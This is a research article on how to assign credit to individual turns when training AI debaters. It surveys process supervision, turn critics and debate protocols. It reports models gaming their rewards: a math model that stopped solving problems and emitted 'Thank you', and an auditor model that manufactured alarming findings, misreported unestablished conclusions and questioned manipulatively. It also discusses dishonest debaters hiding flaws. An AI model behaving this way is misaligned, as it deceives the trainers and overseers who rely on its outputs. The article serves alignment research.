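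Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, measured how much rhetoric can shift the verdict over a whole debate. They had 369 people judge six-turn AI debates about detective stories, after rewriting one side's arguments to add, for example, professional jargon or logical fallacies. The changes shifted verdicts towards the manipulated side by 8.6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.9 to 14.2. This figure may overstate the danger, because the researchers kept only manipulations that had swayed at least one AI judge. They also left the other side's speeches unchanged, so the opponent never responded to the manipulations. An immediate turn reward creates the same situation in every debate, since it rewards Bob before Alice can reply, while a final reward at least gives her the chance to respond.

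Immediate rewards also discourage preparation. In *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe a human debate about whether the water level changes when an iceberg melts. The honest debater asked whether the answer would be the same if the ice had an uneven density. The dishonest debater pretended not to understand and asked a question of their own. The honest debater's question could have made the opponent commit to a position, but it asserted nothing, so a judge had little reason to change their view. If such questions earn no reward, a debater will learn to stop asking them.

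Concessions are even less attractive. Bob might begin by agreeing that the other 25 numbers on Alice's list are prime, which leaves the judge with only the number 91 to check. But the concession makes Alice look reliable, so Bob's probability might fall from 0.3 to 0.2. He would then lose 0.1 for a useful move.

A trainer who knows the right answer can reduce this problem. *Beyond Solo and Consistency* (2026) describes a system that learns which messages to pass between cooperating AI agents. A step that turns a wrong answer into a right one receives a reward of 2a, where a sets the size of the rewards. A step that leaves the answer wrong receives a penalty of only a/(N − 1), where N is the number of agents in a round. With five agents, four unproductive steps followed by a successful one still receive a total reward of a. But this scheme needs the right answers, which a debate trainer usually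 won't have.

Repetition is another problem, especially if the judge marks each turn for quality. Bob can state that 91 = 7 × 13 in turns 2, 4, 6 and 8 and get the mark four times. Rewarding him for the change in the judge's probability helps, because repeating a point to a judge who is already convinced changes little. But if Alice's denials keep lowering the judge's probability from 0.8 to 0.6, Bob gets another 0.2 each time he repeats himself and raises it back to 0.8.

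Debaters repeat themselves even without this incentive. Michael and colleagues found that 35% of the text GPT-4 quoted had already appeared in the same debate, compared with 3% for human debaters. Barnes and colleagues saw human debaters restate the most compelling part of their argument when they should have been narrowing the disagreement.

Rewards for separate objections may also teach Bob to avoid the fatal one. Suppose the judge gives 0.2 for each fair but minor complaint, such as that Alice showed no method or that her list is out of order, and 0.6 for giving the factors of 91. Four minor complaints in four turns earn 0.8. If Bob gives the factors first, the judge is convinced and the minor complaints no longer earn anything, so he gets only 0.6. Irving and colleagues wanted the opposite incentive. In their version of debate, exposing one flaw in an opponent's argument is enough, which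 allows a short debate to settle a complicated question.

Finally, a sound refutation can look weak until the opponent responds. Bob says that 91 is divisible by 7. The judge tries the quick tests, finds nothing wrong with Alice's claim, and suspects that Bob is bluffing, so the judge lowers him from 0.3 to 0.2. Alice then replies that 7 × 13 is 93. The judge does the multiplication, gets 91, and raises Bob to 0.9. Bob loses 0.1 for the refutation because the rise of 0.7 comes during Alice's turn. Counting every change up to his next turn would give him +0.6.

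Crediting a turn with all the later changes would remove these incentives, as the shaping theorem implies, but the interim judgement would then serve only as a baseline. Hubinger's *AI safety via market making* keeps an immediate reward but bases it on a forecast of what a person will believe at the end of the procedure. One model makes the forecast, and a second writes arguments that change it as much as possible. If the forecast is good, an invented quotation that somebody will soon expose hardly changes it. Michael and colleagues similarly suggest using a learned forecast of a debate's outcome as the reward at each turn. The reward would then depend less on the judge's present opinion and more on the forecaster's accuracy.

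### The case for judging single statements

The best argument for rewarding individual turns is that a judge may be even worse at assessing a whole debate than a single turn. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate of 100 statements in which the judge can follow only three at a time. In theory such a judge could still judge the debate correctly, but they worry that people judging this way would make more mistakes.

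Human judges lose track even in short debates. In 38% of the wrong verdicts that Michael and colleagues analysed, the judge had missed a clear argument by the honest debater, although the average debate lasted fewer than three rounds. Barnes and colleagues found that intelligent, motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate struggled to remember which objections the debaters had answered, which let the dishonest debater steer attention elsewhere. When the verdict is wrong, the final reward gives the honest debater nothing for an argument that the judge would have accepted after reading it on its own.

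The comparison with Go is also too pessimistic about some statements. The value of a Go move depends entirely on the moves that might follow it, but 91 = 7 × 13 is true whatever anyone says next. A judge who checks it can reward Bob for saying it even if forty confusing turns follow.

The mock jurors provide some support for judging evidence in small pieces. Qiao and Lagnado asked them how likely each piece of evidence would be if the defendant were guilty and if not, then calculated from their answers what they should believe. Jurors who gave a judgment after every piece stayed close to the calculated values. Those who judged the defence evidence as a whole, after the prosecution's, ended at 50% when their own answers implied 63%. The step-by-step jurors were more consistent with their own estimates of the evidence's strength, even though the order of the evidence affected their final judgments.

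AI judges can also compare individual speeches reasonably well. According to *Debatable Intelligence* (2025), strong models rank debate speeches much as people do, though they distribute their scores differently. This difference matters less in training, which compares each reward with an average from the same judge. Still, people can agree that a speech is good even when its central claim is false.

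A judge can check that a statement is true without learning whether it matters. Bob could earn a reward in every turn by correctly naming another prime, without showing that Alice's total is wrong. To know that 7 × 13 matters, the judge has to remember that Alice's answer depends on 91. So checking a single statement works best when the debate has already narrowed the dispute to that statement.

### Marking the decisive turn afterwards

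The judge could instead reread the debate once it is over and mark the turn that decided it. By then the judge has seen Alice expose an invented quotation or get 7 × 13 wrong, so it is less likely to be misled by rhetoric that had not yet been answered or by refutations that took several turns. If the marks divide a fixed reward for winning among the winner's turns, Bob can't increase his total by repeating himself or adding minor complaints.

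The difficulty that Irving and colleagues described remains in hindsight, since their amateur could see the complete game. The transcript records only the debate that happened, so it can't show what the verdict would have been without a given turn. A strong Go program can mark an amateur's mistakes because it can estimate how other moves would have turned out, but the judge in a debate is usually weaker than the debaters.

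The closest evidence on how well AI models can identify the turn that matters comes from failure attribution, the task of finding what went wrong in a record of AI agents at work. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines the step to be found as the earliest one whose error ultimately causes the failure. Step accuracy is how often a model finds that step, and agent accuracy is how often it names the right agent, even if it picks the wrong step. In a debate, we already know from the verdict which debater failed, so only step accuracy would help with credit assignment.

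*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) tests three ways to have a model find the step that caused a failure. The model can read the whole record at once, go through it one step at a time until it finds a mistake, or repeatedly halve the record, choosing the half that contains the mistake. Reading the whole record is like judging a debate in hindsight, while going step by step is closer to judging it as it unfolds. *Automatic Failure Attribution and Critical Step Prediction Method for Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) says that all three have low accuracy and that the models often confuse symptoms with causes. In the primes debate, that would mean blaming Alice's false assurance in turn 3 when the error was in turn 1. Models have improved since 2025, but nobody appears to have published a test of how well they find the decisive turn in a debate.

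The question may also have more than one reasonable answer. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) presents a benchmark that accepts several accounts of the same failure. If Bob points to 91 in turn 2 and gives its factors only in turn 4, he needed both turns to win, and a judge who must choose one will give the other too little credit.

A trainer can check a mark without rerunning the debate. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026) measures how far an argument weakens a model's support for its earlier position by comparing the model's responses to the argument and to neutral filler. The trainer could likewise replace Bob's second turn with filler and ask a fresh copy of the judge for a verdict. If Bob still wins, the turn probably wasn't decisive. The test is imperfect because Alice's next turn may quote the missing text, or Bob may repeat the factors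 later. A replay avoids the first problem by letting the debaters write new replies, but it takes more computing power.

Marking turns in a debate is harder than marking ordinary records of failed tasks, because the debaters would learn what the marker favors. For example, Bob could end every turn by announcing that he has just refuted Alice's central claim. If that attracts marks, training will reinforce the announcement along with the arithmetic, and the marker will need to check whether each announcement is true.

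## Do step and turn rewards help in other language-model training?

Nobody appears to have published a direct test of whether turn rewards help Bob, which would train one debater on them and another on the verdict alone, then compare the two. *ToMAP* (2025) comes fairly close. It trains one language model to persuade another of a claim, and rewards each message by how far the listener's agreement has moved after the listener replies. The developers used single turns because training on whole conversations directly proved difficult. Unlike a debate, this setup has no independent judge, because the listener both replies and supplies the score, and neither model is rewarded for exposing a trick.

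The evidence therefore has to come from related work, mostly on mathematics, software agents and training critics. In most of these experiments, a program can check the answer and no opponent tries to undo the model's good work. Turn rewards that fail under these easier conditions are unlikely to do better with a judge who can be persuaded, and those that succeed might still fail in a debate.

### Marking each step of a solution

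Outcome supervision is feedback based only on the final answer, and process supervision is feedback on every step. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues compared the two on mathematical word problems in 2022. Feedback on each step can show where a solution went wrong and can also reveal when a solution reaches the right answer through bad reasoning.

In 2023 Lightman and colleagues had people check every step of a model's solutions, then trained a verifier to predict their judgments. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), a review of ways to improve models after their main training, puts the gain over outcome supervision at about 8%.

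That gain came from a verifier that assessed finished solutions. Training a model on the verifier's scores is riskier, because the model can adapt its writing to whatever the verifier scores highly. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) note in *Stop Summation* that DeepSeek listed step-scoring models among its unsuccessful attempts in training its R1 reasoning model.

### How much does a final reward leave out?

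It seems obvious that a mark for every step must contain far more information than one total. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that under certain conditions the difference is modest. They start with a fixed set of past attempts, each with only a total reward R. They then look for a way of scoring individual steps whose scores add up to the recorded totals as closely as possible:

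r̂ = argmin over r of Σ (r(τ) − R)².

Here τ is one attempt, and r(τ) is the sum of r's scores for the steps in τ. Any training method that needs step rewards can use r̂.

Errors in the fitted scores can go unnoticed if they cancel. The scores might overrate Bob's turn 2 by 0.3 and underrate his turn 4 by 0.3, and the totals would still match. But if many attempts pass through the same position and then continue differently, the errors before and after that position can't keep cancelling. Some of the totals would then be wrong, and the errors would show up in the fit.

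For a policy π, the resulting error is at most about

|J_r̂(π) − J(π)| ≲ H^(3/2) √(C log(|𝓡|/δ) / n),

with probability at least 1 − δ. J(π) is the policy's true average reward, J_r̂(π) is its average under the fitted scores, H is the number of steps, n is the number of recorded attempts, and |𝓡| is the number of candidate scoring functions. C measures coverage. It compares how often π takes a given action in a given position with how often the policy that produced the data did so, and takes the largest such ratio. Learning from step rewards needs good coverage too, so a final reward costs extra data only by a factor that grows polynomially with the number of steps.

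The coverage condition is a serious problem for debate. If the position is the whole transcript, two debates share a position only when they match word for word up to that point. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that when a language model's position contains all the text so far, C is essentially the ratio for the entire sequence. Suppose a new version of Bob is twice as likely as the old one to make each of ten choices. The complete debate is then 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as likely as before, so C is at least 1,024 and the bound guarantees very little.

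A shorter description of the position could help, because many debates might then share a position such as "Bob has named 91 but hasn't given its factors". This would be valid only if the description kept everything that affects the rest of the debate, including whatever the judge remembers about the speakers' tone. The theorem also assumes a fixed environment, but in self-play, old debates become worse evidence whenever Alice learns a new reply.

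*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) extends the analysis to a learner that gathers its own data. With good coverage, final rewards again do nearly as well as step rewards. However, the researchers also construct two-step problems in which the number of attempts needed to learn grows exponentially with the number of features, d, with final rewards, but only as about d² with step rewards. Although the construction is artificial, it shows that a final reward can be inadequate even when the sequence is short.

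They also warn that a learner can get stuck if it fits step scores to the totals and then explores as if those scores were right, because it may never collect the data that would correct them. In debate, a forecaster trained on few attempts to factorise 91 might undervalue them. Bob would then rarely try, so the forecaster would get few examples that could correct its forecast.

Another result from Jia and colleagues supports rewarding changes in Bob's prospects instead of the prospects themselves. Take any fixed policy μ and use its advantages as step rewards. For any other policy π,

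J(π) = J(μ) + E_π[Σₜ A^μ(sₜ, aₜ)].

The first term is a constant, so the policy with the highest total step reward also has the highest true reward. Using μ's action values as step rewards doesn't guarantee this. In the paper's counterexample, the policy that scores best under those values falls short of the true optimum by at least a third of the maximum reward. Adding up the judge's probabilities that Bob will win has the same problem, because it can reward him for leading through much of a debate he loses.

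### Scoring a case by its weakest step

These theorems assume exact rewards or well-behaved estimates. Cheng and colleagues show how quickly training can go wrong when a learned model scores the steps. They trained several models on competition mathematics, using a 7-billion-parameter model to score each step. This scoring model had learned from a large set of human marks and was among the best open models at finding errors.

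The usual rule credits each step with the sum of the scores from that step to the end. With this rule, training of a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model collapsed at update 25. By update 80, the model's average score on five benchmarks had fallen from 39.5 before training to around 30. The marker tended to give high scores to steps in which the model thought about how to approach the problem. Those steps avoided the risk of a wrong solution, so the model learned to keep thinking about problems without solving them.

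Their alternative judges a solution by its worst step. If w is the worst step and r₁, …, r_n are the scores, the return from step t is

Gₜ = min(rₜ, …, r_n) if t ≤ w, and 0 if t > w.

Each step up to and including the worst one gets the worst step's score, because those steps led to it, and later steps get nothing. In practice the researchers use a smooth version that weights each score r in proportion to exp(−r/T), with T = 0.1, so low scores count the most.

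With this rule, training on the marker's scores alone reached a reported average of 49.3, about the same as the 48.3 from training on whether the final answer was right. It also reached the same accuracy on one of the benchmarks with roughly 30% as many updates, which is evidence that step rewards can speed up learning.

It still didn't stop the gaming. Around update 270, the marker's scores rose while the share of correct answers fell sharply. The model had started giving irrelevant replies such as "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or no reply at all. The marker scores each step without information about whether anything follows, so it didn't penalise a polite remark. In another variant, a baseline that penalised solutions with many steps led the model to put its whole solution into a single step.

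Including some final rewards fixed the problem. When the researchers supplied correct answers for about 800 of 8,000 problems and used the marker throughout, training was as stable as with final rewards alone. The average score rose to 53.3, although nearly all of the improvement over the marker alone came from one small set of contest problems.

The weakest-step rule suits an argument that a single refutation can defeat. Alice's list contains 25 true entries and one false one. If each true entry scores 0.1 and the false one scores −1, the sum is +1.5, and she can raise it by adding true but useless remarks. The weakest-step rule uses the minimum instead, which stays at −1 however many such remarks she adds.

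The matching rule for Bob is to score only his best objection. With the earlier marks of 0.2 for each minor complaint and 0.6 for the factors of 91, four minor complaints would score 0.2 in total, and repeating the factors would still score 0.6.

Both rules depend entirely on one extreme mark, which makes the judge's mistakes more harmful. If the judge accepts 5% of baseless objections, and its errors are independent, Bob can make ten baseless objections and have about a 40% chance that at least one succeeds. Alice would then have a reason to write as little as possible, since every extra line gives Bob something else to object to. Letting her answer each objection before the judge marks it should help, but only if the judge can follow her answer.

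Because Cheng and colleagues worked on mathematics, they could also detect the problem when the marker's scores diverged from the correct answers. In debate, the corresponding check is the verdict, but the same weaknesses in the judge may affect both the verdict and the scores.

### Agents that work over many turns

An agent working on a long task is more like a debater than a model writing one solution is, because something else happens between its turns. Some of these agents are still trained with plain final rewards. *OpenWebRL* (2026) trains an agent to browse websites and gives every turn of an attempt the same advantage. It does not divide by the number of turns, since that would weaken the signal from harder tasks that need more steps. Other recent papers propose alternatives. *T2SPO* (2026) derives training signals for individual steps from the results of whole attempts, and *ProAS*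 (2026) adjusts credit according to the agent's progress.

Pernot and Retault (2026), in *Drowning in Routine*, offer a theory of when such methods should pay off. A coding agent makes a few important choices, such as which file to repair, and spends many other turns on routine work, such as choosing how to run the tests. They call the share of turns whose choices affect the result the decision density, ρ. If the number of important turns stays fixed while routine turns accumulate, the signal-to-noise ratio with exact turn credit, divided by the ratio with a shared final reward, grows in proportion to

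1/√ρ.

When important turns become four times rarer, the advantage of exact turn credit doubles. Training with only a final reward therefore needs four times as many attempts relative to training with exact turn credit as it did before. In a small artificial environment, this law explained 99.9% of the variation in the measured advantage as the frequency of important turns changed fifty-fold.

Bob's closing thanks are a routine turn in this sense. But routine turns add noise only if the model still varies them, so if Bob learns to end every debate with the same sentence, that sentence stops adding noise. The benefit also depends on accurate forecasts, and it stops growing once the variance of the forecaster's errors exceeds ρ. A debate with one critique and one rebuttal can contain few routine turns, so the theory predicts the smallest benefit for the kind of short debate that researchers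 have mostly used in training.

#### Turn critics with and without the answer

*SWEET-RL* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested turn credit on a more realistic task. An agent had to write a Python function from an incomplete description. For up to ten rounds, it could ask questions of a larger model that had access to a reference solution. The agent succeeded if its function passed all ten hidden tests.

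The comparison method used pairs of complete conversations and trained the agent towards the more successful one. The new method first trained a critic to give each turn an advantage, A. The critic learned only from results, by minimising

−log σ(Σₜ βA(turn t of the better conversation) − Σₜ βA(turn t of the worse one)),

where σ is the logistic function and β is a constant. This makes the turn advantages add up to more for the better conversation. The researchers then sampled 16 candidate messages at each turn, ranked them by the critic's values, and trained the agent to prefer the higher half.

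The agent's success rate was 34.4% when trained on whole conversations and 40.4% when trained with a critic that scored each turn. The critic could read the reference solution, but the agent could not. When the critic couldn't read the solution either, the success rate was only 31.2%, lower than with whole-conversation training. The critic also needed plenty of data, and with 3,000 training conversations it did worse than the simpler whole-conversation method.

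A language model not trained for the task was a poor substitute for the critic. When Zhou and colleagues asked one to choose between candidate turns, it improved the results only a little, even when given the reference solution, and length and format easily distracted it. Anyone who trains debaters by simply asking a judge to score each turn would be relying on the same sort of model.

Debate is meant for questions where nobody has a reference solution, so such a trainer could give a critic the right answers only for practice questions. The critic could still read the rest of the debate before estimating a turn's value, as a judge does when marking the decisive turn afterwards.

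#### Turn rewards that made an agent worse

Hand-made turn rewards have worked less well. In *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration*, Modecrua, Kaewtawee and colleagues (2026) trained agents to handle requests from simulated airline customers. The agents could look up and change bookings, and an attempt counted as a success if the database ended in the right state.

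The first set of turn rewards gave 1 for an action that matched the reference solution, 0.3 for a look-up, and 0.1 for any other change to the database. But look-ups were equally common in successful and failed attempts, so rewarding them gave the agent no information about how to succeed. The researchers then measured how strongly each kind of action correlated with success and used the results to calibrate the rewards. They set the reward for look-ups to zero and penalised changes that didn't match the reference.

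The table gives success rates from both studies. "Final reward" means that training used only the results of whole conversations.

| Task and study | Model | Final reward | Turn credit |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Writing Python functions (Zhou and colleagues) | Llama 3.1, 8B | 34.4% | 40.4%; 31.2% if the critic lacks the reference solution |
| Writing Python functions (Zhou and colleagues) | Llama 3.1, 70B | 41.8% | 45.6% |
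| Airline requests (Modecrua and colleagues) | Qwen3.5, 4B | 64.6% | 57.3% at first; 66.7% after calibration |
| Airline requests (Modecrua and colleagues) | Qwen3, 30B | 68.0% | 54.0% at first; 69.5% after calibration |

The airline results are weaker evidence than they seem. Each success rate comes from 200 test conversations, so a gain of one or two points from calibrated rewards could easily be luck. The 14-point loss from the first turn rewards is hard to interpret because the runs used different learning rates. Modecrua and colleagues attribute 70% of the gap to that difference. Another run of the larger model, with a final reward and the ordinary group-average method, also scored 54.0%, so the choice of algorithm and settings may have mattered as much as the turn rewards.

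A trainer could easily copy this calibration in debate by checking whether quotations, concessions or complaints about layout occur more often in debates that Bob wins, and setting the turn rewards to match. But a debate verdict can be mistaken, while success in the airline tasks depended on whether the database was actually right. If the judge tends to believe confident speakers, they will win more often, and calibration will add a turn reward for sounding confident.

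#### Vetoing bad turns

Jiang and colleagues trained models on Werewolf, a game that resembles debate more closely. A few players secretly belong to the werewolf team and try to mislead the villagers, who try to identify them and vote them out. One side always wins, so a reward based only on the result gives the winners credit even when every player has talked nonsense. The small models did repeat the game's instructions and mix languages in games they won.

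The researchers therefore had GPT-5 check each turn for natural language, some reasoning and the right format. If a turn failed, they set its reward to zero, so it gained no credit from a win. They also began with human games and stopped training early when too many turns failed the checks. Without these measures, training usually broke down.

In separate tests on conversations such as haggling over a price, their model outperformed one trained on rewards for individual utterances. Each of the two held 100 conversations with the same untrained model. This is only modest evidence for final rewards, because the two models also differed in whether they had practised in live conversations.

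A veto gives Bob less incentive to game the check than a bonus does, because he can't increase his reward by passing it repeatedly. Kenton and colleagues already use a similar rule for format in debate training, replacing a debater's whole reward with −1 when it fails to produce a valid reasoning section. When advantages can be positive or negative, a veto should remove only positive credit. Setting every failed turn's advantage to zero would also remove the penalty from failed turns in debates that Bob lost.

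The checks can't establish whether an objection is true, though. "Your list is wrong because 89 is divisible by 7" is natural, reasoned and well formatted, so it would pass even though it is false. A veto can filter out obviously bad turns and leave more of the training signal for the argument, but someone still has to check whether the objection is true.

### Rewarding a critic for being right

Critics are the closest parallel to Bob. A trainer can reward a critique because its judgement is correct, or because it leads to a good result when another model reads it. The second reward is more like a verdict, since it depends on how that model responds.

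*Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) rewards a critique for its effect on the later revision. One model writes a program, the critic comments on it, and the first model revises it. Tests in a sandbox, an isolated environment for running code, then show whether the revised program works. A critique that sounds devastating but doesn't help to fix the program gets no reward, which removes much of the incentive for empty rhetoric.

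A reward like this can still leave the critic poor at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. Suppose Bob always tells Alice to check her list for multiples of 7. If she wrongly included 91, the advice may lead her to remove it. If her list was already right, she checks it and changes nothing. This advice sometimes raises Bob's reward and never lowers it, so he has little reason to learn which lists contain a mistake.

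*Critique-RL* (2025) deals with this by training the critic in two stages. The first directly rewards the critic for correctly judging whether an answer is right. The second rewards it for giving helpful feedback while maintaining its ability to judge answers. The aim is to avoid a critic that is too conservative, which would let 91 pass, or too aggressive, which would find fault with a correct list.

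Work on debate gives some support for teaching Bob to recognise errors before he has to win arguments about them. When Kenton and colleagues trained a critic on its own, it learned more easily from a direct reward for classifying solutions than from a reward for leading the judge to the right verdict.

The direct reward can only be used on questions with known answers, though the skill might transfer to other questions. Bob can also earn it without refuting Alice, because he can learn that a list is probably wrong from its length or her hesitant style without finding 7 × 13. Training him to give a reason that another reader can check would still require the verdict or something like it.

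A trainer could combine the approaches on checkable problems. After Bob's critique, a separate copy of the solver would revise Alice's answer, and a program would count the primes. Bob would then get credit for naming the factors even if the judge had ignored him. If no program could check the answer, someone would have to judge whether the revision improved it, and Bob could again benefit from misleading them.

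### Comparing two investigations

Anthropic's research on automated auditors suggests that changing the form of the final judgement can help without turn rewards. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained a language model to question another model over many turns and look for hidden bad behaviour. Like Bob, the auditor has to look for a flaw that may not exist and, if it finds one, report it convincingly.

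They first scored each investigation on its own. One reward measured how concerning the findings were, and another was a pass or fail on models whose instructions contained a planted behaviour. The auditor gamed both, learning to manufacture alarming results or to announce conclusions it hadn't established. Training with the pass-or-fail reward also made its questioning aggressive and manipulative.

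The researchers then had a judge compare two investigations of the same model in the same scenario, which gave a more robust reward. The best auditor, trained from the small model Haiku 4.5, scored 72.7 for audit quality, against 68.0 for the larger Opus 4.6. The trained auditor stopped pressing for a confession and came to rely on controlled experiments, in which it varied the scenario and recorded how the model under investigation responded.

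A single comparison was therefore enough to train a model to carry out a long investigation, without separate rewards for each turn. The rewards that failed were also final rewards, so we can't tell from the study whether good turn rewards would have sped up learning. But the results do suggest trying to improve the final verdict before splitting a bad one into rewards for individual turns.

Comparisons would fit well with replays in debate. When the training program has sampled several critiques of the same solution, the judge could see two of them side by side. "Your method is unclear" might earn a decent score on its own, but it looks weak beside "91 = 7 × 13". Comparisons require more judging, since comparing every pair among eight critiques takes 28 comparisons, but a trainer could use only some of the pairs.

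Rosu and Wang found that the auditor also had to train on harmless models to keep false alarms low, and the best auditor spent half of its training on them. Bob's equivalent of a harmless model is a correct solution, where the best critique is "I found no error". An ordinary debate verdict doesn't reward him for saying so, because Alice wins.

Comparing Bob's critiques could make this worse. If Alice's list is correct and both critiques invent a mistake, one still wins the comparison, and training reinforces the more convincing invention. The auditor's trainers could prevent this because they knew which models were harmless. A debate trainer can prevent it the same way on practice questions. On a question that nobody can answer, though, Bob's reward for finding no error would again depend on the judge.

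## Can the rules of the debate make the verdict settle a single claim?

The methods so far let the debaters say what they like, then estimate which turn decided the verdict. The rules can instead make each round narrow the dispute until the judge has one small claim to check. The verdict then shows where the fault lay, because nothing else is left in dispute.

### Halving the range

Irving and colleagues describe a prime-counting debate that works this way. Suppose Alice claims there are 26 primes below 100. She must also say how many lie in each half of the range, and her two counts must add up to 26. If the total is wrong, at least one of the counts is wrong too. Bob picks the half he disputes, Alice splits that half, and so on. The true counts are in brackets.

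| Range in dispute | Alice's count, lower half | Alice's count, upper half | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–99 | 0–49: 15 (15) | 50–99: 11 (10) | upper |
| 50–99 | 50–74: 6 (6) | 75–99: 5 (4) | upper |
| 75–99 | 75–87: 2 (2) | 88–99: 3 (2) | upper |
| 88–99 | 88–93: 2 (1) | 94–99: 1 (1) | lower |
| 88–93 | 88–90: 1 (1) | 91–93: 1 (0) | upper |
| 91–93 | 91: 1 (0) | 92–93: 0 (0) | lower |

After six choices, the only question left is whether 91 is prime. The judge checks a few additions and tests one number. A range up to a billion would take about 30 choices.

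Under these rules, Bob has no closing turn in which to thank the judge. Alice can move her extra prime from one range to another but can't get rid of it, so if she loses, the blame belongs to her opening answer. If Bob wins, all six of his choices were right, because a wrong choice would have led to a range that Alice had counted correctly. It is therefore fair to give every turn of a win the same credit, which was crude in the free-form debate. The trainer learns less when Bob loses, because either Alice was right all along or Bob chose wrongly at some turn, and the verdict doesn't show which turn.

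Whether an early choice is rewarded also still depends on the choices several levels down. A Bob who guesses at random wins one debate in 64. Choosing the right half first raises his chance to only one in 32, while the right choice at the last step, in the range 91–93, wins outright. He'll therefore tend to learn the last choice first, although guessing gets him that far in only one debate in 32. Once he gets each later choice right 95% of the time, a correct first choice wins 77% of debates, and its effect on the verdict becomes easy to see.

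### Naming the first mistake

Counts are easy to split because the halves must add up to the whole. For proofs, Irving and colleagues rely on a commitment instead. In their example, a critic says that a proof thousands of pages long is wrong and that its first mistake is Lemma 23.8 on page 1729. The defender replies that the lemma follows from Theorem 14.2 by Definition 17.6.

The word "first" matters because it means the critic has accepted everything before Lemma 23.8. They can't answer by attacking Theorem 14.2, then whatever supports it, and so on, so they have to dispute the inference itself. The debate continues until it reaches a logical step the judge can check, perhaps without understanding the terms in it. Irving and colleagues expected readers to be uneasy about this, since a person checking unfamiliar mathematics may well miss a hidden flaw.

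An experiment with handwritten digits gives some evidence that making the liar commit to an answer helps the honest debater. When the liar no longer had to name a digit in advance, the honest debater's win rate fell from 88.9% to 74.4%.

A later protocol has the critic go straight to the disputed step. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) shows that human judgement of a single step can be enough, provided the debater defending the answer can write out the whole argument. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) describes the version for computations that involve chance. One debater states the probability of each next step, and the other either accepts it or stops the debate to dispute it. The ruling on the disputed probability decides the debate.

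Here nearly all the credit belongs to the decision to stop, but the critic gets only one challenge. If the first mistake is in Lemma 20.1 and the critic challenges Lemma 23.8, which follows from what came before it, the critic loses even though the proof is wrong.

### One objection at a time

Barnes and colleagues designed a protocol for ordinary arguments and tried it on people debating physics questions. In each round, both debaters make an argument of two to four claims and then object to parts of the other's argument. A debater can concede an objection, which adds it to their own argument, or challenge it. If any objections are challenged, the next round is about only one of them. Whoever wins the last round wins the debate.

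In one example, a dishonest debater says there are nine primes up to 20, and the honest debater says there are eight. They next dispute whether there are five primes up to 10 or four, and then whether there are two primes between 5 and 10 or one. The dishonest debater is relying on the word "between", which might or might not include 5. The honest debater can question a copy of the opponent from earlier in the debate, which hasn't seen the later rounds. The copy answers that "between" means greater than 5, so the claim of two primes is false. If the copy had included 5, the honest debater would have attacked the way the claims were combined.

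The reward depends only on who wins the final round, so debaters should judge each earlier choice by how it affects their chance of winning that round. A dishonest debater with a 10% chance of winning gains by raising any objection that improves those odds. The honest debater should challenge the objection only if doing so gives a better chance of winning than conceding.

Barnes and colleagues didn't settle who should choose the objection for the next round. In their tests, they let the dishonest debater choose as a precaution. In a later version, which Barnes and Christiano describe in *Debate update*, a debater gives up a small part of its score to choose. If only one debater is willing to do this, that debater chooses. If both are, one is picked at random, and if neither is, the debate ends. The penalty discourages a debater from returning to the same question forever.

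That version also changes the payoff when debaters state probabilities. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true. The honest debater says 98% and the dishonest one says 99.99%. If the judge rewards whoever was closer to the outcome, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano instead score each debater by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what turned out to be true. The dishonest debater then scores 0.03 bits more than the honest one when the claim is true and 7.6 bits less when it's false, so the honest debater scores about 0.12 bits higher on average.

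Barnes and colleagues worried that their judge might reward complete honesty without reliably rewarding a debater for lying less, which would leave training without a signal for gradual improvement. One reader replied that if both debaters lie, the one who lies more blatantly will usually get caught sooner, so lying less would earn some reward. That seems plausible for blatant lies, but it doesn't help with lies that nobody can locate.

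### When neither debater can find the flaw

Barnes and Christiano found that dishonest debaters could often build an argument with a fatal error that neither side could find. In their simplest example, a quick test shows both debaters that a large number isn't prime, but neither can factorise it. The dishonest debater claims that the number has no factor below some point X and that it has none above X. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false but has to guess which, and has to guess again each time the debate splits the range.

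This is known as the obfuscated arguments problem. It interferes with credit assignment because the verdict settles the wrong claim. Bob says correctly that Alice's argument contains an error, picks one of her claims at random, and loses because that claim is true. With ten claims at each of two levels, he finds the error in one debate out of 100. Replays would measure the value of each choice more precisely, but he still wouldn't know where the error was.

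A sound argument can also lose if the debate narrows to an awkward part of it. Barnes and Christiano wrote an honest argument about melting icebergs with more than 20 claims, and judged that the honest side would probably lose if the debate came down to one particular claim. The debater would have needed to go back and rebuild that part of the argument. In other arguments, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident in a small claim to favour the honest side, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to expect.

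Some arguments have no false step. Suppose Alice claims that a fair simulation of 1,000 coin tosses gave 700 heads, and lists every toss. Each toss is plausible, but a total of 700 heads is almost impossible. Irving and colleagues raise this problem for any simulation that involves chance. Bob might win by pointing to a statistic in which the noise should have evened out, but they don't believe such a statistic always exists. They raise a similar concern about conclusions that rest on many pieces of weak evidence. Focusing on one piece works when the pieces simply add up, but may not work otherwise.

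### Paying Bob for good probabilities

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes rules under which Bob doesn't have to locate the error. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each combination of them is to be true. Alice then tries to continue on a subclaim that Bob has misjudged.

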